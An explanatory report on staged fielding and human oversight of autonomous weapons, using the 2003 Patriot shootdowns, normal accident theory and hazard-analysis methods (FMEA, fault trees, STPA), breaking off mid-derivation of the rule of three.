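# Staged fielding and human oversight of autonomous weapons whose failures are rare but severe

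## What staged fielding and human oversight mean for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. People write the criteria in advance and decide where and when to switch the weapon on, and its software then picks the particular aircraft, radar or vehicle. Armed forces have had such weapons since the early 1980s. Such a weapon can work well almost always and still fail badly when several small faults coincide. Because no person has to approve each attack, it may attack the wrong thing several times before anyone understands what is happening.

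Human oversight and staged fielding are the two safeguards usually discussed for autonomous weapons. Human oversight keeps a person in a position to approve or stop each attack. Staged fielding introduces the weapon in steps, each with more units, wider uses or less human approval than the last. Both depend on conditions that can't safely be assumed. Oversight helps only if the person can recognise a bad attack in time, and staging helps only if the weapon's faults come to light while few copies are in service.

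### Three kinds of human control

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) sorted weapons by what a person can do once the weapon is running. A weapon with a human in the loop, also commonly called "semi-autonomous", waits for a person to approve each attack. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can watch the weapon and intervene while it operates.

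The US Army's C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming shells over a base, is an example of a weapon with a human in the loop. Its radar and computer detect and track the shells and aim the gun, and a soldier gives permission to fire, mainly to check that the gun won't hit a friendly aircraft. With that soldier in place, C-RAM is not strictly an autonomous weapon.

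C-RAM is a land version of the Phalanx, a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, described the Phalanx's automatic mode to Jordan Schneider. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on the algorithm, which then targets and hits them by itself. The operator can also switch it off, so a human is on the loop. Control of the two guns differs mostly because their crews use them differently, so a force fielding a weapon in stages can move it from one kind of control to another without changing much of the hardware.

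The standard example of a weapon with the human out of the loop is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, or flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for radars and dives into the first one that fits its target criteria. The crew who launch it need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be. According to Scharre, it can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, and the crew may have no way to call it back.

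These labels describe what a person is allowed to do, which is sometimes much more than they have time to do. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where a steering wheel in front of an inattentive passenger gives only the illusion of control.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A Phalanx in automatic mode therefore counts, even with a sailor watching it. The definition is less clear when applied to mines. They arguably fit it, since they detonate on whoever triggers them, but the Department excludes them from the directive, along with cyber weapons.

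The boundary between autonomous weapons and ordinary guided missiles is harder to draw. The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals, and nobody controls it after launch. It still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot fired it at a particular radar and its flight of about four and a half minutes gives it little chance to find another. A Harpy could carry the same seeker and software and still be an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose the radar it will hit. The distinction depends on who picked the target, so a semi-autonomous weapon may fly its whole course without human supervision. In Horowitz's example, the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school, and the missile hits it anyway.

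Drones in Ukraine are even harder to classify. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and according to Horowitz, some Ukrainian weapons can now fly the last kilometre without a pilot, perhaps using a stored library of permitted targets. If the pilot had already selected a tank and the drone only completes the attack, it resembles the HARM. If the link fails before the pilot has selected a target and the drone then finds a tank that matches the library, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, which treats a model of tank as a class of targets rather than a target somebody selected. One design could plausibly do either, depending on when the link fails.

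For questions of safety, the task a machine performs is a better criterion for autonomy than its sophistication, because how sophisticated a machine is and how much a person controls it are separate matters. A friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile is lost whether the mistake came from a neural network or a set of rules. Some people would still draw the line by sophistication. Scharre noted that everyday speech uses "automatic" for simple devices that react to a threshold, "automated" for complex systems that follow rules, and sometimes reserves "autonomous" for machines that learn or adapt. On that usage the Phalanx, which follows fixed rules, is only automated.

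The wording matters because many promises depend on it. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) recounts a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic asked that year for contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz found the position reasonable but the phrase unhelpful, since nobody knows what it covers. Official statements are no clearer. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine referred to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Phalanx in automatic mode does both, so the official's statement can be true only if the software in a Phalanx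 is not AI, or if "select" has a narrower meaning than in the department's own directive.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people suppose it does. Before the policy was rewritten in 2023, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase never appears in it. The wording may change again, because a presidential memo of June 2026 ordered an updated directive. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only updating, but conceded that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

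The same uncertainty affects the talks at the United Nations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, but it is unclear whether that would cover a weapon that behaves predictably for years and then fails. Scharre called it a misunderstanding to describe complex systems as simply unpredictable. In his view, their behaviour may be predictable under most conditions, and the problem is that nobody can verify it under all of them.

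According to Horowitz, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many of their systems, like the Phalanx, are automated and follow fixed rules. Newer designs pair a loitering munition with an image classifier trained on something specific, such as Russian tanks. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that weapons with autonomous capabilities and varying degrees of human oversight have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These accounts are not a full inventory of what is in use in 2026, and an observer who examines the wreck of a drone often can't tell whether a person or the software chose its last target.

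### Wrong engagements and risk

A wrong engagement is an attack on something the operators did not intend to attack. The US policy term is "unintended engagement", which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. The victims may be civilians, friendly forces or enemy forces. Scharre described an autonomous drone that destroys a genuine enemy radar while on patrol during a crisis. The drone does exactly what its programmers specified, but the engagement is still wrong because no one had decided to start shooting.

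Risk combines the probability that the weapon will behave contrary to its operators' intentions with the consequence, which is the harm it could do before someone corrects it or it stops on its own. Scharre calls this harm damage potential. Both probability and consequence depend on where and how the weapon is used, so a figure measured over an empty desert range is a poor guide to the risk beside a busy airport.

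Multiplying the chance of a failure by its severity gives an average harm, which is useful but can mislead. Losing one drone every month and losing one airliner every few decades might do similar average harm on some scale, but no commander would treat them alike. Failures of autonomous weapons tend to be rare and severe, like the loss of the airliner. Scharre allowed that such a weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worried that every copy runs the same software. A flaw in that software is present in every unit, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

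A weapon that never fires would never hit friendly forces, but it would also be useless. The Department of Defense therefore asks for an acceptable level of risk in a weapon that still does its job. Someone has to set that level and then find out whether the weapon meets it.

### The two purposes of staging

In American usage, fielding a weapon means putting it into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Even the first stage of a staged fielding is therefore real service, with live ammunition and possibly against an enemy. The weapon must meet a set of conditions, called a gate, before it moves to each later stage.

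One purpose of fielding a weapon in stages is to learn how it performs in conditions that nobody thought to include in earlier trials, such as tired crews, odd weather, badly maintained radios and an adversary trying to deceive the sensors. The Pentagon currently puts great weight on this kind of learning. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter from the leaders of Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. They promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems grow and which the department cuts. Such evidence is good for distinguishing weapons that fight well from those that do not, but it is much less useful for finding an error that occurs once in a million opportunities, because a competition contains far fewer opportunities than that.

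The other purpose of staged fielding is to limit the harm if the weapon fails. Two units can shoot down fewer aircraft than sixty, and a force can keep the two away from crowded airspace or have a person approve each shot. This protection works even if nobody learns anything from the first stage, but it lasts only until the force fields more units.

The two purposes conflict. Learning about rare events requires fielding many units over a long time in varied conditions, so that the events have enough opportunities to occur. Limiting harm requires fielding few units in a narrow role. The central difficulty with a weapon whose failures are rare but severe is therefore that a failure may be too rare to appear in a small early stage and too severe to accept in a large later one. Even a dangerous weapon would quite often complete the first stage without a failure.

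Some rare failures happen by chance, when small faults line up, a pattern that the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident. Others are certain to occur, but only under a condition that did not arise in the early stage of fielding. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had missed the interaction between the date line and the software. No amount of flying on the near side of the line would have revealed the fault, and it affected all eight aircraft at once when they crossed.

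### A hypothetical air-defence system

Numbers show how wide the gap can be. Consider an invented air-defence system, whose round figures match no real weapon. Each unit follows 100 friendly tracks a day, a friendly track being one friendly aircraft followed on radar and so one opportunity for a wrong engagement. Each unit carries 16 interceptors, the missiles it fires at hostile aircraft, and can launch one every 10 seconds. Stage one puts 2 units into service for 30 days, stage two puts 10 units into service for 90 days, and full fielding means 60 units. The requirement is at most one wrong engagement per million friendly tracks. (Civil airliners would need a requirement of their own.)

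| | Units | Duration | Friendly tracks | Interceptors carried at one time | Average number of wrong engagements at exactly the required rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 2 | 30 days | 6,000 | 32 | 0.006 |
| Stage two | 10 | 90 days | 90,000 | 160 | 0.09 |
| Full fielding | 60 | each year | 2,190,000 | 960 | about 2.2 |

The requirement allows one error per million friendly tracks, but the two early stages together yield only 96,000, less than a tenth of that number. Sixty units would reach the same total in 16 days. A weapon ten times worse than the requirement would average 0.06 wrong engagements in stage one, so that stage would very probably end without any. At full fielding, the same weapon would attack a friendly aircraft about once every 17 days. Even a weapon that exactly meets the requirement would do so about twice a year, a rate some air forces might accept in a major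 war but not in peacetime.

The same annual rate can also come from two isolated errors in a year or from one afternoon when a shared software fault makes several units fire together. A unit that keeps firing launches its last interceptor two and a half minutes after its first. With 100 friendly tracks a day, or about four an hour, few friendly aircraft would normally be in view during that time. The danger is greater when the sky is crowded, for instance when a large formation returns from a raid, and a 30-day stage with two units might not include such a period.

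## Finding the ways small failures can combine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each loss came from a combination of several faults and ordinary circumstances, most of which would have done little harm alone. Anyone fielding a similar weapon would want to find such combinations beforehand. How far that is possible depends on whether the Patriot combinations were unforeseeable, or whether people had already noticed most of the contributing factors and not acted on them.

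The Patriots were in Iraq mainly to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft, although crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A Patriot battery tracks objects on radar, and its software classifies them by flight path and other features. Depending on its settings, the battery then either waits for the crew's approval to fire or fires without it.

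### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. (Scharre dates the loss to 24 March.) The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry.

The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), the equipment that answers a challenge from a friendly radar, worked when the ground crew checked it before the engines started. It later failed, most likely because it lost electrical power, and no cockpit warning alerted the aircrew. They thought it was still working, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed.

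The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. Their battery could send challenges in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that every coalition aircraft was using. The Board thought the poor link to headquarters might have made those codes harder to obtain.

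The Tornado's descent then happened to match the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and when they challenged it they got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to recognising false alarms. They fired, in line with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

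The British findings suggest that the three systems that failed (automated target identification, IFF and the human in the loop) were linked, although Scharre describes them as separate and independent. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the IFF failure helped to cause the misidentification. The crew had little information beyond the software's symbol and the same missing reply. The late communications equipment may also have removed two safeguards, the wider air picture and the Mode 1 codes. Their loss would then be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. A planner who counted three barriers between the Patriot and a friendly aircraft would have greatly overestimated the protection.

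Investigators also differed over the causes of the misidentification. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command traced it to a failure in the Tornado's transponder, the part of the IFF that replies. The British Board included that failure among eight contributory factors, most of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army was using it. Fixing only the transponder would leave the Patriot's criteria unchanged.

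### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot fire brought down one of two F/A-18s returning from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, had named the Patriot as one of his main worries about flying over Iraq.

The two accounts of the shootdown disagree on important steps. In Scharre's version, the Army had put its Patriots on standby after the loss of the Tornado, to prevent them from firing automatically. One battery then picked up a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The track probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars in a non-standard way. The operator brought the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but its automatic-fire setting was on, so it launched as soon as it was ready. The operator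 either didn't know about the setting or forgot it in the rush. Nobody has established why the Patriot missile then hit the F/A-18, though its seeker may have found the jet nearby.

US Central Command released a summary in December 2004, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different sequence. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also labelled the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

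The accounts are easier to reconcile on the false track than on the launch. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". A real jet could therefore have produced a false missile track. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that some of the reported missiles did not exist and others were friendly aircraft. It remains unclear whether someone ordered a launch or only told the battery to get ready. A clearer display of the firing mode would help prevent a repeat only if nobody meant to launch.

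Communications had opposite effects in the two shootdowns. The battery that hit the Tornado was nearly cut off, and the Board thought a better air picture would probably have helped its crew. In the April shootdown, according to Central Command, the batteries and command centre were in contact, and the operators at each took the others' mistake as confirmation of their own. Better links would therefore help only if they carried reports based on independent observations.

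### How rare the failures were

The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. Those two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes an F-16 whose pilot, after a Patriot radar locked on to his aircraft, fired at the battery and destroyed its radar.

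The rate of wrongful shootdowns depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity for a mistake. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, with roughly one wrongful shootdown per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that the Patriots' possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If each observation counts as one friendly track and there were at least two million, the Patriot met the requirement set for the invented air-defence system described earlier, at most one wrong engagement per million friendly tracks, even though it killed three airmen in a month.

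The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's design was a poor match for the Iraq war. The system was largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, which made sense against a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for each enemy missile the Patriots engaged. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very good classifier will produce a worrying share of false alarms.

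### Perrow's two conditions

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents offers one explanation for the shootdowns. He argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in a system that has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts of the system can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time for anyone to step in.

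The textbook example of small failures combining is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells from Perrow. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The backup cooling did not work because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it was closed. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

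The loss of the Tornado meets the condition of tight coupling, though some of the tightness was chosen. The crew had a minute, and under their doctrine they were to use as little of it as possible. Waiting was risky, since a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. The case for complex interactions is weaker. Nobody had predicted that exact combination, but people knew about several of its elements. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Ding, citing other work by Scharre, adds that operational testing had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

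The F/A-18 is a better example of a normal accident. Ghost tracks could arise between radars that were each working properly, so inspecting either one could have revealed nothing wrong. Safeguards can also interact with the other parts of a system. On Scharre's account, the Army's precaution after the Tornado became part of the next accident. Keeping batteries on standby gave crews some slack, because a battery on standby couldn't fire by itself. But it also meant that if a battery's automatic-fire setting was on, an order to get ready became an order to fire at whatever the software classified as a threat.

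When F-22 computers failed at the international date line, the interaction was unexpected but the coupling was loose. The pilots had time to respond, and they followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The fault was also easy to test for. A simulated flight across the date line would probably have revealed it, but nobody had thought that the line might affect an aircraft's software.

If Perrow is right, better training and more careful engineering will reduce accidents but never eliminate them. He thought people must live with the risk of the most dangerous systems, shut them down or radically redesign them. For an air-defence weapon, redesign would mean fewer connections between parts and more time between detection and launch.

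The theory is less helpful for deciding whether a particular weapon is safe enough. An accident that is inevitable "over a long enough time horizon", in Scharre's phrase, might come next month or in 300 years, and a force could reasonably accept the latter. Scharre concedes that designers often can't predict the rate. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any accident will look like a unique coincidence when described in enough detail.

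### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations and often cite the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines as examples. In Ding's summary, such organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, work hard to learn from failures, and can move authority up or down as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

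The Navy's SUBSAFE programme is perhaps the best evidence for this view. The Navy set it up within months of the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, which sank during a deep dive in 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The programme covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and those that let it surface after flooding. Records must show that each material, weld and test for these parts met its specification, and auditors outside the construction programme check the records before the Navy certifies the submarine. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It has lost one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

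The Army could do something similar for the Patriot by picking out the few functions that must not fail, such as identifying friendly aircraft and controlling permission to launch, and requiring evidence that they work before a battery goes into service. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes and no communications equipment of its own, so it would surely have failed this requirement. But the commander would then have had to leave troops without the battery's protection when the coalition feared chemical warheads, a greater risk than keeping a submarine in port usually creates.

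There are other reasons to doubt that SUBSAFE would transfer easily to autonomous weapons. Sea pressure follows known laws and doesn't adapt to a new hull, as an enemy might adapt to a new weapon. Ding points out that much of the research on high-reliability organisations concerns operations outside combat, where safety has some protection from competing goals. He also doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have done much better in 2003, because the IFF problems left them so little time and information for overruling the software. Later research on those crews paid particular attention to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

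Still, the theory of high-reliability organisations, which stresses learning from near misses, accounts well for the Army's failure to act on warnings. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, according to Scharre. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots had also fired at false targets during the 1991 Gulf War.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another aircraft. Janes quotes the Navy's finding that the contributing factors included too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which presumably means that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. High-reliability organisations are supposed to make a habit of training together and challenging mistakes. The Navy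 also runs SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, so excellent practice in one part of a service evidently doesn't spread to the others by itself.

### Ding's case against the development process

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both theories focus too much on what happens after a weapon enters service. He traces many accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made years earlier, and cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

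Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds and finally tests the system. The people who will operate the system usually try it only near the end. He argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Controls and displays are confusing. Developers don't learn how crews will really use the system, so some hazards stay hidden. And by the time crews report a hazard, the design has become too expensive to change.

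A Patriot failure in 1991 illustrates the last two problems. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, and a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction but had not treated it as urgent, because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer running for so long.

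Ding then examines three accidents and one success:

- In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out from successive readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor who had served on warships in Vietnam, had fought for such an indicator and lost.
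- For the Patriot shootdowns, Ding relies heavily on John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot units, who regarded the acquisition process as the greatest obstacle to safer performance. An Army review that began by examining the vigilance of Patriot operators ended by warning against putting too much blame on them.
- In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled the ship's steering and engines. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on human factors, and a later survey found that crews overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls.
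- In 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to schedule the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded the program, developers who were in regular contact with its users fixed it within 12 hours.

This is good evidence that poor development can contribute to an accident, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Ding worked backwards from accidents and didn't compare them with systems developed by the waterfall method that never had a serious accident. His one successful example is a scheduling tool in a single operation, and he acknowledges both that limit and the lower stakes. A program that launches missiles is also harder to change overnight, because a correction can introduce a new interaction and earlier tests may no longer apply.

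The Patriot shootdowns only partly support Ding's argument. Of the eight factors the British Board listed for the Tornado, the classification criteria are clearly a matter of software design, but the missing codes, the faulty transponder and the aircraft's route are not. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit normal accident theory. The long-standing weakness of IFF fits his argument, but it is equally consistent with blaming the Army for failing to learn from exercises.

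Ding recommends involving operators while the requirements are still open and developing the software in short cycles of trial and correction. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also treats brittle and opaque software as a design problem rather than an operator problem. It recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is fielded. Operating practices can still change afterward. The Army changed how it operated its Patriots within days of the loss of the Tornado, although that hurried change seems to have contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

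A force could combine these remedies. It could ask operators to help write the requirements, audit a few critical functions and still assume that everyone will miss some combinations of failures. It would then want a method for finding as many of those combinations as possible.

### Three ways of searching for combinations

Analysts cannot check every combination of conditions. If 100 conditions might matter, there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 186 billion groups of eight, the number of factors behind the loss of the Tornado. Analysts therefore need a way to pick out the few combinations that could do harm. Three established methods do this differently, and the F/A-18 shootdown shows how much the choice of method matters.

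Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would happen next, how serious that would be and whether anyone would notice. The method is thorough and fairly simple, and it would have suited part of the Tornado case well. One line of the worksheet would read "IFF loses power; no reply to challenges; no cockpit warning". Such a line should lead to the change the RAF later decided on, which was to make the warning work in every failure mode.

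FMEA is much less useful for the F/A-18 case, because it normally considers one failure at a time and most of the equipment was working. An analyst might well list "radar reports a missile that does not exist" but would be unlikely to trace it to a second, healthy radar nearby. The analysis would probably omit the automatic-fire setting and the ready status, since both worked as intended.

A fault tree begins with the harm and works backwards. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, then the events that could cause it, and joins them by "and" where all are necessary and by "or" where any one is enough. On Scharre's account, a simplified tree for a Patriot hitting a friendly aircraft after a false alarm would be:

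**Hit = T and F and (C or (A and R))**

Here T is a false missile track, F is a friendly aircraft within reach of the missile's seeker, C is the crew approving the launch, A is the automatic-fire setting being on, and R is the battery being at ready. The tree has two minimal cut sets, which are combinations just enough to cause a hit: {T, F, C} and {T, F, A, R}. In the second, nobody approves the launch, so the tree would have shown a way round the human safeguard.

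The four events in that combination are related, however. A false track makes a crew bring the battery to ready, so R is very likely once T has happened. Reports from two batteries can also be related, even though they look like independent confirmation. If both radars are following the same aircraft and interfering with each other, one cause can mislead both. A fault tree can include shared causes, but only if the analyst knows about them and thinks to look for them. Someone who had never heard of ghost tracks would not have included this interference as a cause of T.

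System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control and does not assume that any part has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with colleagues. The analyst works through four steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a friendly aircraft, and the hazard is a battery launching when no enemy missile is present.
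2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The command centre directs the crew, the crew control the battery's software, and the software controls the launcher. Tracks, settings and status reports travel in the other direction.
3. For each command, consider whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. "Go to ready" is dangerous when automatic fire is on and the track is false.
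4. Work out why someone might give that command anyway. The crew may believe that "ready" only prepares the battery, the display may not make the firing mode obvious, or another unit may seem to have confirmed the track.

Steps three and four lead almost directly to what Scharre describes. They would also have covered Central Command's version, in which the command centre ordered a launch because several reports agreed. STPA would have prompted the analyst to ask how a crew could receive a false track, but a radar specialist would have had to supply the physics of the ghost track.

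The table gives a judgement of what each method could have found, assuming competent analysts who also talked to Patriot crews.

| Step in the F/A-18 shootdown | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby radars create a false missile track | Finds the false track, probably not its cause | Finds the cause only if the analyst already knows of it | Prompts a search for the cause, but a specialist must supply it |
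| Batteries and command centre reinforce one another's mistake | Unlikely | Yes, if the analyst looks for shared causes | Yes |
| Automatic fire stays on while the battery is on standby | Only if the worksheet includes operator errors | Yes | Yes |
| The order to "ready" causes a launch | Unlikely, since the equipment works as designed | Yes, in combination with automatic fire | Yes, very directly |
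| The missile finds the F/A-18 | Perhaps, as a seeker failure | Yes, as a necessary condition | Partly, as a reason why launching at nothing is dangerous |

All three methods look more effective when the accident is already known. An STPA of a whole air-defence network would list a great many dangerous commands and possible reasons for them, and "go to ready" would be only one of them. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so someone must decide which ones deserve a test or a redesign. A fault tree can help with that decision if its input probabilities are sound, and FMEA remains the cheapest way to catch a missing cockpit warning. For a weapon whose worst failures may involve no broken parts, STPA is probably the best method to start with, followed by the other two.

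Finding every hazard would not have been enough on its own to prevent the Tornado shootdown in 2003. The Army already had evidence from tests and exercises of two of the main causes, the weak IFF and the confusion between aircraft and anti-radiation missiles. Each hazard that an analysis finds therefore needs a named person who must either fix it or accept it in writing, and the crews need to know about any hazards that remain.

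### What an enemy adds

Scharre regards the presence of an opponent as the crucial difference between military systems and the others that Perrow's theory covers. Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon has an opponent who gains when it fails. Small failures rarely combine by accident because several unrelated things must happen at once. An enemy who discovers a dangerous combination can cause some of those things deliberately, at the worst moment, and can do so repeatedly.

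Suppose an enemy learned that a defence system tended to mistake descending aircraft for missiles when their IFF did not reply. It could jam the replies just as a large formation was coming home to land, and launch cheap decoys at the same time so that the crew had too many tracks to examine and switched to automatic fire. An analyst who judged each of these conditions unlikely and multiplied their probabilities would get a reassuringly low figure, but it would not apply to this attack because the enemy would have made the conditions coincide.

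Scharre distinguishes hacking, in which an enemy interferes with the weapon's software, from spoofing, in which the enemy sends it false data. In what he calls behavioural hacking, the enemy exploits the weapon's predictable reactions, so the weapon may work exactly as its designers intended. FMEA has no obvious place for this, since no part has failed. An analyst using a fault tree or STPA can add the enemy as a possible cause of each false track or missing reply, but has to guess at equipment and tactics the enemy is keeping secret.

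Interactions between rival machines are harder still to find in advance. Scharre gives the example of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. An initial official report blamed an automated sale that set off a reaction among high-speed trading programs. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and researchers still disagreed about how much each factor contributed. Competing firms don't show one another their algorithms, so nobody could have tested the combination beforehand. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can halt two armies' weapons when they react to each other.

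Analysts searching for dangerous combinations of failures also have to consider weapons an enemy might have, even if it never uses them. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because an opponent might have had any of them, and the Tornado happened to fit. The British Board recommended narrower criteria based on what Iraq was known to possess. These would have been safer for friendly aircraft but would have left the battery exposed if the intelligence was wrong. Analysts face that trade-off again whenever the opponent acquires a new missile or the weapon moves to another theatre.

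## Calculating what a trial without failures proves

Even a careful search for dangerous combinations will miss some of them, so a force also has to test the weapon and count its failures. If the weapon rarely fails, the count will usually be zero, and someone has to decide how much that proves.

Suppose the invented air-defence system completes both early stages, 96,000 friendly tracks in all, without firing at a friendly aircraft. That result is rather weak evidence that the system meets its requirement of at most one wrong engagement per million tracks, even though it may seem like a good reason to field all 60 units.

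### The rule of three

Suppose every friendly track has the same probability p of a wrong engagement, and the outcome on one track does not affect the outcome on any other. The probability of getting through one track without a wrong engagement is then 1 − p, and the probability of getting through n tracks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody knows p, but a large p would make a clean trial unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have produced a clean trial less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

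**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

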